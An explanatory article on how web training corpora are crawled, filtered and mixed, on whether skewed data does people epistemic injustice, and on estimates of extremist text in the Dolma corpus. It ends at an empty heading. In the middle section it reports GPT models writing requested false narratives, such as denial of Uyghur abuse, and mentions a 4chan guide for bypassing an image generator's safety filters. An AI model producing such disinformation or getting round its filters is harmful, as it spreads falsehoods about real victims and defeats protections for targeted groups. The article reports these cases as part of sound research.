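# How web-scale training data carries epistemic injustice and extremist content into language-model answers

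## How web text reaches an answer, and what epistemic injustice means

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns from a training corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Some languages and countries fill far more of the web than others, some governments publish in bulk to sway readers, and extremists wrote part of it. What a model says about a novelist, a religious minority or a war depends on this text, and on how developers altered the text before training and the model afterwards.

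Epistemic injustice is a wrong that people suffer as knowers, when others disbelieve them because of who they are or lack the concepts to understand them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) with human speakers and hearers in mind. Critics have since applied it to language models trained on web text, and whether it fits depends a good deal on how those models work.

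### From a web page to a training corpus

Most commercial developers do not publish what they train on. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) reports that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, not even its size. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that most developers do not publish their filtering scripts. Open corpora therefore give the best view of the process, though commercial pipelines may differ in ways outsiders cannot check. One of the most fully documented is Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes it step by step.

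Suppose a public library in Kisumu, Kenya, publishes a page in English on the history of its neighbourhood. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, first has to reach that page. The makers of most open corpora rely on Common Crawl, a small non-profit with a public archive that goes back to 2008. Common Crawl put its November 2026 crawl at 2.2 billion pages, but even a crawl of that size is a sample of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the organisation's main crawl engineer, who called the idea that the archive holds the entire web "absolutely not true".

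Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality to help decide which sites to visit and how deeply. The score is high when few links separate a site from the rest of the web, so a library site that few others link to scores low. The score is a poor measure of quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that it varies with a site's language and that, by one widely used quality test, visiting sites in order of centrality yielded fewer good pages than visiting them at random. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) says that choosing training text by such scores could also under-represent regions and languages with sparser links, but it did not measure the effect. Common Crawl has acknowledged its tilt towards English, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

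The crawler saves the library's page as code, including menus and cookie notices. An extraction program then tries to keep only the prose, and how well it does this affects the model trained on the text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes the building of the open corpus FineWeb, compares two small models. One was trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text files and the other on text extracted more carefully from the same kind of source. The second scored clearly better.

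Filters, which are rules and classifiers, then remove text before training. In Dolma 3, rules about form account for most of the removals. Documents that are too short or too long make up 40 per cent of the starting pool, those with too many symbols or too few letters another 22 per cent, and those that repeat themselves 12.5 per cent. A blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and pornography, removes less than 1 per cent.

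The language filter's effect is harder to judge from the totals. A classifier scores how likely each document is to be English, and Dolma 3 drops everything below 0.65. That step removes only 2.4 per cent of the pool, because Ettinger and colleagues run it late to save computing time. FineWeb applied the same threshold near the start, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 60 per cent of documents failed it. For the first version of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues used a looser threshold and still lost 61.7 per cent of the data by size. Presumably the rules on length, symbols and repetition had already removed most of the non-English pages in Dolma 3 before the language filter ran. If the librarian in Kisumu had written in Dholuo or Swahili, Dolma 3 would have dropped the page.

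Some corpora also use a blocklist of words. C4, an early corpus that many later developers reused, leaves out any page that contains a single word from a list of "bad words". If the library's page quotes a slur from a colonial court record, C4 drops the whole page. A toxicity classifier is meant to be subtler. It learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive, then scores new text. Soldaini and colleagues trained two, one for "hate" and one for sexual or otherwise "NSFW" content, and deleted every sentence that scored above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text, and a cut-off of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 per cent. The stricter setting generally produced better models on their tests, but they chose the lenient one because the strict one would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word).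 The amount of hostile text left in the corpus therefore depended partly on how much text the team needed. The web steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for Dolma 3 include no toxicity classifier.

Removing duplicates changes the numbers again. Common Crawl revisits pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had addresses that were new to it. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls. Its makers first delete exact copies, which were two-thirds of the documents left after filtering. They then delete near-copies, whose short runs of tokens overlap by about 80 per cent or more, and finally long passages that recur across documents. This process reduces a press release reprinted on a thousand sites to one document, but it may keep all of a thousand reworded versions.

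Removing more duplicates does not always improve training data. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They settled on removing copies within each crawl separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

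A quality classifier then scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble examples that the developers picked. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's examples for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The filter kept a page unlike those only if a random draw selected it. The positive examples for Dolma 3 are mostly questions with answers and conversations with chatbots, so the library's page scores higher the more it reads like a helpful reply. Soldaini and colleagues concede in a footnote that such criteria are "inherently ideological".

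To make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and kept the pages it scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on the subset did better on exam questions but was worse at predicting text from the extremist-friendly forums Gab and 4chan and tweets in African American English, so the filter moved the corpus away from both kinds of text.

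The last decision is how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, then chose the mixture they predicted would score best on a set of benchmarks heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. This greatly increased the share of science and software. Within each topic, they dropped the worst pages and included the best up to seven times. The Kisumu page might therefore be left out, used once or used seven times, depending on its topic and how it reads.

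| Stage of Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
| --- | --- |
| 104 crawls, 2013 to 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, form and language | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty is kept. Many of the discarded documents were repeat captures of the same page, so the share of distinct writing lost is smaller. The remaining web pages supply 76.1 per cent of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the mixture. Academic papers in PDF form supply 13.6 per cent, computer code 6.9 per cent, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together 0.04 per cent.

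### Why frequent associations become likely answers

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes this corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model so that the token that actually follows becomes a little more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it grows as that probability falls.

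A made-up example shows where this leads. Suppose the phrase "the surgeon picked up" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, followed 800 times by "his" and 200 times by "her". If the model gives "his" the probability *p* and "her" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5 this comes to 0.69, at *p* = 0.95 to 0.64, and at *p* = 0.8 to 0.50, which is the minimum. The model does best when it matches the proportions in the text. The calculation does not use the actual proportion of surgeons who are men. A page that the developers repeat seven times counts seven times in the sum, so their choices about the training mixture directly affect the model's probabilities.

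Language models have far too few parameters to store every context separately, so they treat similar contexts alike. This lets them complete sentences that no one has written before, but it also means that a subject with little coverage takes on the associations of similar subjects with more. If the corpus has a handful of pages on Kisumu and a great many on "African cities", a model will tend to fill gaps about Kisumu with what it learned about African cities in general.

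### Three routes into an answer

A web source can affect an answer because the model learned from it in pretraining or post-training, or because a search program fetched it when the user asked the question.

Pretraining is by far the largest of these in volume. For the bigger Olmo 3 model it took about 47 days, including a shorter final phase in which the developers fed in selected and partly artificial text. Nearly 6 per cent of that phase consisted of multiple-choice questions that another language model had made from Reddit threads. A source can therefore influence a model even when none of its sentences reach the model in their original form.

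Post-training, which took about nine days, turns a program that continues text into one that answers people. The Olmo 3 developers give the model example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewards for good performance, such as solving a math problem correctly. Other models, also trained on web corpora, wrote many of the examples. Developers can also use post-training to teach a model to refuse a question, hedge, or present several sides of a dispute.

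In live search, which researchers call retrieval, the system sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from some of the resulting pages along with the user's question. The model's parameters don't change, and it still predicts its answer in the usual way, but the added text makes some continuations far more probable. An answer can therefore be shaped by a page published the same day, or by one that a filter removed from the training data years ago.

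A chatbot that repeats a false story about a massacre may have learned it from the corpus, picked it up from an example answer, or retrieved it a second earlier from a propaganda site. The result can look the same to a user in all three cases, but the fixes have little in common. Cleaning the corpus does not correct a bad search result, and the model's learned associations remain even if the search engine improves.

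### What Fricker meant by epistemic injustice

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) sets out the two forms of epistemic injustice that Fricker distinguished. One is testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who they are. For example, a woman tells a mechanic that her brakes grind when she turns left, and he sends her away without looking because he assumes that women know nothing about cars. If he doubts her because he has just tested the brakes, he may be wrong, but he has not done her an injustice of this kind. Kay and colleagues give a graver example from Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' reports of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

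Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of their experience, or make others understand it, because shared concepts were developed without their group's input. For example, a transgender patient may live in a town where nobody has heard of gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's gender and body. The patient struggles to describe what is wrong, and even a kind, attentive doctor doesn't understand, because neither of them has the concept. People whom institutions cannot understand also have trouble getting healthcare, jobs and housing.

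Fricker held that dismissing a speaker harms everyone, because the hearers also miss what the speaker knows. Critics have objected that Black feminist scholars explored similar ideas earlier and that Fricker gave them too little credit. Kay and colleagues accept the objection but still use Fricker's framework.

Those two terms describe wrongs to people, while omission and misrepresentation describe a model's output. Omission is the absence or under-representation of a person, group or place. For example, an answer about the history of Kisumu might name British railway officials but no Luo residents. Misrepresentation is a stereotyped, hostile or false portrayal, such as an answer that repeats a colonial officer's opinion that the residents were idle. Kay and colleagues cite a similar distinction by the philosopher José Medina, between groups that others fail to see and groups that others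 see wrongly. The difference matters because reducing one problem can worsen the other. Deleting every page that insults a group may also delete much of the corpus's material about that group. Stranisci and Hardmeier found this side effect when they tested common filters.

Researchers who see a problem disagree about its source. Some would remove extremist text from the corpus before training. Others blame the filters, because they exclude people they should protect. A third group is less concerned with the wording of pages than with who publishes them, especially governments that control their own media. Still others blame the model, which may turn a small gap in its data into a large one in its answers.

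## Whether a skewed corpus does people an epistemic injustice

Some critics of language models say that a skewed corpus does people an epistemic injustice. *Equity Bias* (2026) holds that AI systems "commit testimonial and hermeneutical injustice", because models trained on the data of dominant groups play down other voices and lack the concepts to interpret other lives. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) makes the same charge about languages. It argues that a model treats people as less credible when it mistranslates or overlooks what they write in a non-dominant language, and that a corpus without a community's vocabulary makes that community's ideas inaccessible.

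Fricker's two terms, which she devised for people, do not carry over to language models equally well.

### Four ways a model might wrong people as knowers

Kay and colleagues make the most detailed case, with an example for each of four kinds of injustice. All four examples date from 2023.

Kay and colleagues use the term "amplified testimonial injustice" for cases where a model picks up prejudiced accounts from its training data and repeats them to a large audience. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 false narratives, and the model complied for 80 of them. Two months later, GPT-4 complied for all 100. One text, written in the voice of the Chinese Communist Party, denied that Uyghurs had suffered abuse in internment camps. Another claimed that parents bereaved by the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Both texts dismissed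 the accounts of witnesses who had already spoken. The results are weaker evidence about the training data than they appear, because the testers had asked for falsehoods. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was a simulation.

In manipulative testimonial injustice, people deliberately use a model to discredit a group. Users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to bypassing the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and researchers at the investigative outlet Bellingcat used it to produce antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist images. The corpus may have supplied the imagery, but most of the blame surely lies with the users.

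Generative hermeneutical ignorance is the misrepresentation of a group by a model that lacks cultural context. Kay and colleagues take their example from a blogger who looked at pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors grin beside Aztec warriors. (Selfies are a genre in which people smile, so the request itself may explain some of this.)

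The last kind, hermeneutical access injustice, occurs when people get worse information because of who they are, such as the language they speak. Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its figures were lower on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes. The example fits the label awkwardly because, if the lower figures were the wrong ones, the people who got worse information were Turkish and Hebrew speakers, who belong to the more powerful side in each conflict. Kay and colleagues argue that low counts make people who protest the killing seem less credible, which sounds more like testimonial injustice.

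### Answers from one tradition

In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) adds a fifth kind, which he calls generative hermeneutical erasure. It concerns questions about how to make sense of life. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. The Akan people of Ghana have concepts for all of these (*okra*, *sunsum*, *mogya* and *ntoro*), but Mollema reports that no answer mentioned them. The model could define the words when asked, but by default it drew on Western biology, Christianity and popular culture without presenting these as one tradition among several, which Mollema calls a "view from nowhere".

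The argument for harm uses Wittgenstein's image of hinges, which are ideas that people do not question and on which their other questions depend. If Ghanaians come to rely on chatbots for learning and advice, they will keep meeting one set of hinges, and Akan concepts may fall out of use. Mollema thinks the colonial history of ranking European ideas above local ones made this easier. He also cites Atari and colleagues, who found that GPT's answers on values and style of thinking most resembled those of people in rich Western countries. Given the words "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", for instance, an analytic thinker pairs the two foods, while a holistic thinker pairs the bread with the oven that bakes it. ChatGPT strongly favoured analytic pairings.

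One objection is that dominant and marginalised groups share much of what they know. For example, everyone who drives understands the "E" on a fuel gauge. Mollema replies that shared knowledge is safe because it is common in the data, so the ideas that are lost are rare ones with no Western counterpart.

That seems right about where a loss would fall, but four questions to a chatbot show only how it answers by default. Finding out whether Akan concepts are fading, and whether chatbots contribute, would take evidence about what Ghanaians say and think over years. Not every case of this kind starts in the corpus, either. Mollema also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, which gave a stock refusal when asked who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. The refusal seems to come from a rule its developers added later.

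### What a claim of erasure has to specify

Mollema concedes that a chatbot need not answer along Akan lines by default, which leaves open what it should do instead. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), think that claims of erasure often leave such details unstated. They list six components that anyone trying to establish erasure should specify, and work through the example of a program that summarises a news report on a police shooting.

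| Component | Meaning | In the police-shooting summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Who or what the output erases | The officers' part in the death |
| Object of analysis | Where the erasure appears | The summary |
| Background conditions | Unjust patterns the output should not repeat | News media playing down police killings |
| Base knowledge | Information the output ought to reflect | The original article |
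| Alternative | A better output | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the output plays the target down | "died in an officer-involved shooting" hides who fired |

A summary should contain only what its source contains, so if the article didn't identify who fired, the summary has erased nothing. A chatbot's base knowledge, meaning what its answers ought to reflect, is much harder to define. Liu and colleagues note that users may expect a general question-answering system to know about non-Western traditions even if its developers trained it only on English. A developer could not then excuse an omission by saying that the corpus had nothing on the subject. The page in Dholuo that a language filter drops would still be part of the base knowledge.

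In the Akan case, most of the table is easy to fill in. The target is a set of concepts, the object is ChatGPT's answers, and the background is colonial rule. The alternative is harder to fill in. A chatbot could name the tradition it is answering from, ask where the user is from, or set out several traditions side by side. Naming the tradition is easy and would meet the complaint about a view from nowhere, but it would not bring *okra* into the answer. Setting out several traditions would, though someone would have to choose which ones to include.

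Attempts to count omissions face the same difficulty, because under-representation is always relative to some idea of a fair share. A study of "geographic erasure" by Schwöbel and colleagues compared a model's probability of completing "I am from" with a given country to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why that should be the standard rather than, say, where the model's users live.

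### Looking for the prejudiced hearer

Testimonial injustice, in Fricker's sense, needs a hearer whose prejudice leaves a speaker with too little credibility. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, put the shortfall as a formula:

deficit = | reliability − credibility |

Suppose a witness is right nine times in ten, but a hearer treats her as if she were right only half the time. Her credibility deficit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Quaresmini and colleagues call this kind of deficit an injustice only when it is systematic and structured by prejudice about identity.

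A language model is a poor candidate for the role of hearer. Nobody testifies to it during pretraining, and a model that has learned to predict a slur has not disbelieved anyone. Mollema grants AI systems a limited "epistemic agency", enough to make them "quasi-knowers", but says it would be a mistake to credit them with real comprehension. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that machines cannot take responsibility for the worth of what they assert, so a machine's assertion can justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for it. The paper is about machines as speakers, but its point seems to apply to machines as hearers too.

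An institution comes closer to doing people an epistemic injustice when it uses a model to judge them. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, imagines Negasi, an Ethiopian asylum seeker whose true account an automated system rejects because its training data associated Black people with deceit. Negasi gives testimony, and the system takes the place of a prejudiced hearer. Even so, responsibility lies with the people who put the system in charge of asylum claims.

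Developers can be prejudiced, but they read almost none of the pages they remove, and a rule against short documents is not a judgment of the people who wrote them. Miragoli adds that developers often cannot explain why a system acquired a prejudice, so their own bias cannot be the whole cause. Ignorance is less of an excuse once someone has shown them the problem. Kay and colleagues use the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for developers who keep misunderstanding a group after its members have explained themselves.

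Users fit Fricker's account best. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) describes a woman named Kathryn. An American hospital discharged her in July 2020, while she was still unwell, because an algorithm had scored her as being at high risk of opioid misuse. She knew she had never misused drugs, but the hospital trusted the score over her word. Pozzi argues that doctors treat such scores as "markers of trustworthiness". Kay and colleagues generalise the point, arguing that people give algorithms too much credibility and therefore give a person too little.

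Critics objected that doctors unjustly disbelieve patients even without software, and that the core of the problem is automation bias, the habit of over-trusting machines. Pozzi's *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) replies that even if both objections are right, Kathryn has still suffered an injustice, and the objections only shift more of the explanation from the algorithm to the doctor.

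Corpus bias in language models can therefore cause testimonial injustice without being an instance of it. Mollema invents an immigrant, Immanuel, who asks a city's chatbot about housing and reads that immigrants should not live in the centre because they commit crimes. The answer is an insulting misrepresentation, and it becomes testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense if an official then believes the chatbot over Immanuel. NewsGuard's test could not establish such an injustice, because it recorded what the models wrote and not whom anyone disbelieved afterwards.

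### Injustice without a culprit

Many philosophers would say that this search for a guilty hearer is too narrow. Hermeneutical injustice never required a hostile hearer, and Fricker herself has moved toward a broader view of testimonial injustice. In her abstract for the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she describes how the idea has grown from a wrong between two people to include a structural kind, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

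Hermeneutical injustice arises from hermeneutical marginalisation, the exclusion of a group from forming shared concepts. Milano and Prunkl apply this idea to training data in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*. They argue that systems that learn from statistics prevent groups with little or poor data from contributing on equal terms, and that this unequal participation is itself an unjust marginalisation. It can happen without anyone intending it.

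Miragoli traces the exclusion to "epistemic conformism", the design principle of treating information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. In one of Miragoli's examples, a girl called Irina searches online to understand her feelings for other girls and finds mostly heterosexual and sexualised material. She has suffered what Miragoli calls a zetetic injustice, a wrong done to someone as an inquirer. The wrong does not depend on whether a good answer existed. Similarly, a botany student has a complaint if her committee blocks her research into indigenous harvesting methods merely because it conflicts with mainstream assumptions, even if those assumptions turn out to be correct.

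These accounts are more convincing than the attempt to treat a model as prejudiced, but prejudice still plays a part in them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* puts identity prejudice at the root of hermeneutical injustice too. Miragoli also includes prejudice but places it in the flaws of the environment instead of in anyone's mind. An account needs prejudice or something in its place, because scarcity alone is not unjust. The web may hold as little about an obscure board game as about a language with a million speakers, and nobody has wronged the game's players. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* offers one way to tell such cases apart, by locating the injustice in the gap between how much people use a language in life and how much of it exists in digital form.

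Scholars also disagree about when the injustice occurs. For Mollema, marginalisation is a background condition, and the injustice "erupts" when a particular person cannot make sense of an experience or get others to understand it. On that view, a skewed corpus exposes people to injustice, but showing that an injustice has occurred requires finding someone who has suffered it. Milano and Prunkl consider the unequal participation itself unjust. Philosophers who treat epistemic injustice as an unfair distribution of goods such as education and information could establish it more easily still, since poor answers in some languages plainly give their speakers an unequal share of a good. Symons and Alvarado (2022) resist that reading in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* because they think it overlooks the distinct insult of treating someone as less of a knower, which can occur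 even when the person gains materially.

### Omissions that may wrong no one, and the case of the radical right

Not every omission is a wrong. Symons and Alvarado say that an epistemic harm is unjust only when someone's standing as a knower is wrongly reduced because of their marginal or subordinate position. Miragoli observes that conformism screens out minority views regardless of quality, so the excluded views could be those of climate scientists or of neo-Nazis. If a corpus gives little weight to a neo-Nazi's claims about national identity because those claims are false, the speaker's credibility matches their reliability, and there is no credibility deficit.

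Downes (2023), in the University of Exeter doctoral thesis *Epistemic Injustice and the Radical Right*, argues that members of the radical right can themselves suffer epistemic injustice. Political scientists commonly use "extreme right" for movements that reject democracy and "radical right" for those that accept elections but attack minority rights or other limits on majority rule. According to Downes, radical-right speakers suffer testimonial injustice when hearers judge them by a stereotype that ignores this difference, and hermeneutical injustice because society's shared concepts don't accommodate their nostalgic and pessimistic view of society.

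Downes regards the radical right as a serious threat and appeals partly to its opponents' self-interest. People who do not understand a worldview are worse at answering it, so the injustice damages everyone's ability to respond.

The testimonial half of this claim is stronger, because it is a mistake to use a group label to attribute views to people who don't hold them, whoever they are. The hermeneutical half is harder to accept. As Kay and colleagues describe Fricker's account, epistemic injustice falls on groups with less social power, but in several countries radical-right parties sit in parliament or government and have newspapers that share their outlook. Symons and Alvarado would not reject the claim for that reason alone, because they accept that fairly privileged people can suffer epistemic injustice when they are in a subordinate position.

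Downes writes about how people treat one another, but the argument also matters for anyone who regards political text as contamination. The metaphor is common in this literature. Kay and colleagues write of epistemic pollution, and Miragoli of "toxic" environments. It suggests that such text does harm wherever it appears, whatever it says and whoever uses it. A blocklist that drops a radical-right party's whole website applies that idea literally. It removes the party's pension policy along with its attacks on Muslims, so the model has to learn about the party from what others write.

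A developer persuaded by Downes would judge documents by their claims rather than their authors' politics, and would keep enough of the material for a model to explain the worldview accurately. The developer could still remove incitement, and no one would gain a right to have a model repeat their claims as fact. But some of the text kept on these grounds would tell readers not to believe immigrants or Muslims, which is the harm that Kay and colleagues fear a model will amplify.

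## The case for removing extremist text from training data

A model cannot learn extremist text in pretraining if the developer deletes it first. Supporters of removal argue that web corpora contain a lot of this text, that models can memorise it, and that it can pass for ordinary opinion once separated from its source. Deletion also harms the writer less than it would on a social network, because the page stays online for anyone to read. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) write in *Beyond the pale* that free speech is probably not a primary issue here, because a training corpus differs from a person's own post.

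Nikolaev and Mattheis drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open English corpus built by Soldaini and colleagues, to measure how much extremist text it contains. They consider the problem urgent but leave open whether developers should delete extremist text or keep it with proper context.

Soldaini and colleagues filtered the text in Dolma. They ran their hate classifier at its lenient cut-off, left out 26,123 Reddit forums that were banned or "NSFW", and dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three net votes. Nikolaev and Mattheis counted what remained.

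### Three definitions of extremism

Experts do not agree on what extremism is, so Nikolaev and Mattheis tried three definitions.

The UK Government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* covers the promotion of an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create a permissive environment for either. Ministers wrote it to help departments avoid funding or legitimising extremist groups. Under the guidance, officials should consider intention first and, if that is unclear, look for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. "Intolerance" here means active repression, not just strong dislike.

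The extremism researcher J. M. Berger (2018) defines extremism more abstractly, as the belief that the success or survival of one's own group can never be separated from the need for hostile action against another group. By this definition, demanding the arrest of all of a religion's followers is extremist, but disapproving of its teachings is not. Hostile action can be anything from verbal attacks to genocide. Governments can be extremist too, and Berger gives the example of the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the United States.

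The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid described extremism in a 2013 handbook as political expression that the moderate mainstream of a democratic society does not accept. Schmid listed intolerance, opposition to democracy and a preference for violence over persuasion among its typical traits. Because this definition depends on the mainstream, a manifesto that counts as extremist in one country might be a governing party's programme in another.

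The three definitions can classify the same text differently. A post calling for the expulsion of every Roma family from a town fits Berger's definition regardless of its writer's views on parliament. A pamphlet calling for armed rule in place of elections fits the British definition and Schmid's, but fits Berger's only if it also targets an out-group.

### How Nikolaev and Mattheis searched the corpus

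Nikolaev and Mattheis had 200,000 documents, too many for two people to read, so they used four language models for the first pass: Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Each model received a document and one definition, and answered yes or no. They instructed the models to use only the document's content and ignore its source and author. This suits a corpus, where such details are often missing, but it conflicts with the UK guidance, which makes intention and context central. In effect, they tested the wording of the UK definition without the method that goes with it.

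They also checked for consistency by putting all three definitions in one prompt and asking whether the document met any of them. A model that applied the definitions consistently should flag more texts with this combined prompt than with any single definition, including nearly all the texts it had flagged before. Llama failed this check, flagging 1,356 texts under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 with the combined prompt. Only 906 texts were in both sets.

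Another model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked every flagged text using the combined prompt.

| Model | Texts flagged under the combined prompt | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 1,262 | 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 986 | 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 526 | 241 |
| Gemma 4 | 390 | 217 |

The first models' counts differed by a factor of three, but the confirmed counts are close together. This agreement is only limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because GPT-4o mini made the final decision in every row. If it labels too much or too little text as extremist, all four counts are off in the same direction.

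In the last step, Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, closely read 30 texts three times on different days. Gemma had flagged these texts and GPT-4o mini had confirmed them, ten for each definition. She classed a text as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories.

| What the text turned out to be | UK | Berger | Schmid | Total |
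| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| "Mainstreaming" of extreme beliefs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Unproblematic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, and two of those openly called for violence. The tenth was a long left-wing account of radicalisation. The six hate-speech texts targeted groups such as Muslims or Jews. The four unclear texts dealt with local politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not classify them without more context. The one unproblematic text was an argument against extremism.

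Berger's definition drew in the most hate speech, as one might expect from its focus on hostility between groups. But with only ten texts per definition, the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance.

None of the 30 texts promoted jihadism, and only one, a news report, concerned it. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may have deleted much jihadist material before a crawler could save it, because platforms work from official lists of terrorist organisations, which mostly name jihadist groups. Rogers (2025) supports part of this explanation in *The need for greater transparency*, noting that such lists often focus on foreign groups over domestic ones and that platforms often do not classify extreme-right posts as terrorist or violent extremist content. If the explanation is right, it supports the case for removal by showing that consistent enforcement can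 keep an ideology's propaganda out of a corpus.

The absence of jihadist texts from the sample may have more ordinary explanations. Nikolaev and Mattheis mention that the sites in this corpus may have held little jihadist text. Dolma is also almost entirely in English, so its language filter would have dropped propaganda in Arabic. The sample of 30 texts is also small. If one in twenty of the confirmed documents were jihadist, a random 30 would still include none about one time in five.

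### How many extremist documents there may be

Sixteen of the 30 texts were either extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore assume that about half of the confirmed documents are genuine cases, which gives roughly 100 in the sample. They put the non-code part of Dolma at about 5 billion documents, so the estimate for the whole corpus is

100 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 2,000

5 billion ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 million documents.

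If they had overcounted by a factor of ten, 250,000 would remain, which is why they write of "hundreds of thousands" of potentially very harmful documents. Their total of 5 billion documents is rounded. Soldaini and colleagues list 4,367 million documents in version 1.6 of Dolma, of which 210 million are code. At the same rate, the documents other than code would include about 2.1 million potentially very harmful ones.

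The estimate of one half is the least certain number in the calculation. Sixteen out of 30 is 53 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 70 per cent. Applied to the 217 texts that Gemma flagged and GPT-4o mini confirmed, that range gives about 80 to 150 documents in the sample, or 2 to 3.8 million in a corpus of 5 billion. It also assumes that the 30 texts were typical of the 217, which they may not be, because Mattheis read equal numbers for each definition. A different sample of 200,000 documents would also have given a somewhat different count.

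The estimate also combines extremist texts with others, since Mattheis judged only ten of the 30 to be extremist. Counting those ten alone gives about 1 in 2,800, or 1.8 million documents. Explicit calls for violence would number perhaps 360,000, but that figure is based on two texts.

None of these numbers include extremist texts that the models missed. Nikolaev and Mattheis could not recheck the documents that the models had rejected, and a small sample would probably have contained too few extremist texts to be informative. Their results suggest that the number missed is not negligible. GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of the texts Llama selected and 217 of those Gemma selected, so Gemma must have missed at least 63 texts that GPT-4o mini accepted. GPT-4o mini may have wrongly rejected others, and nobody read those either.

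Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because missed documents can only raise the total. The term is slightly too strong, because the share of genuine cases could be closer to a third than a half. But the order of magnitude looks sound, and only a very large error would mean there is no problem.

It is harder to say how far this applies to other models. Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have learned from the documents in Dolma, because most of those documents come from Common Crawl and other widely used collections. That is plausible for the pages in general, but a commercial developer with stricter filters could have removed many of the extremist ones.

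### Earlier audits of Common Crawl and C4

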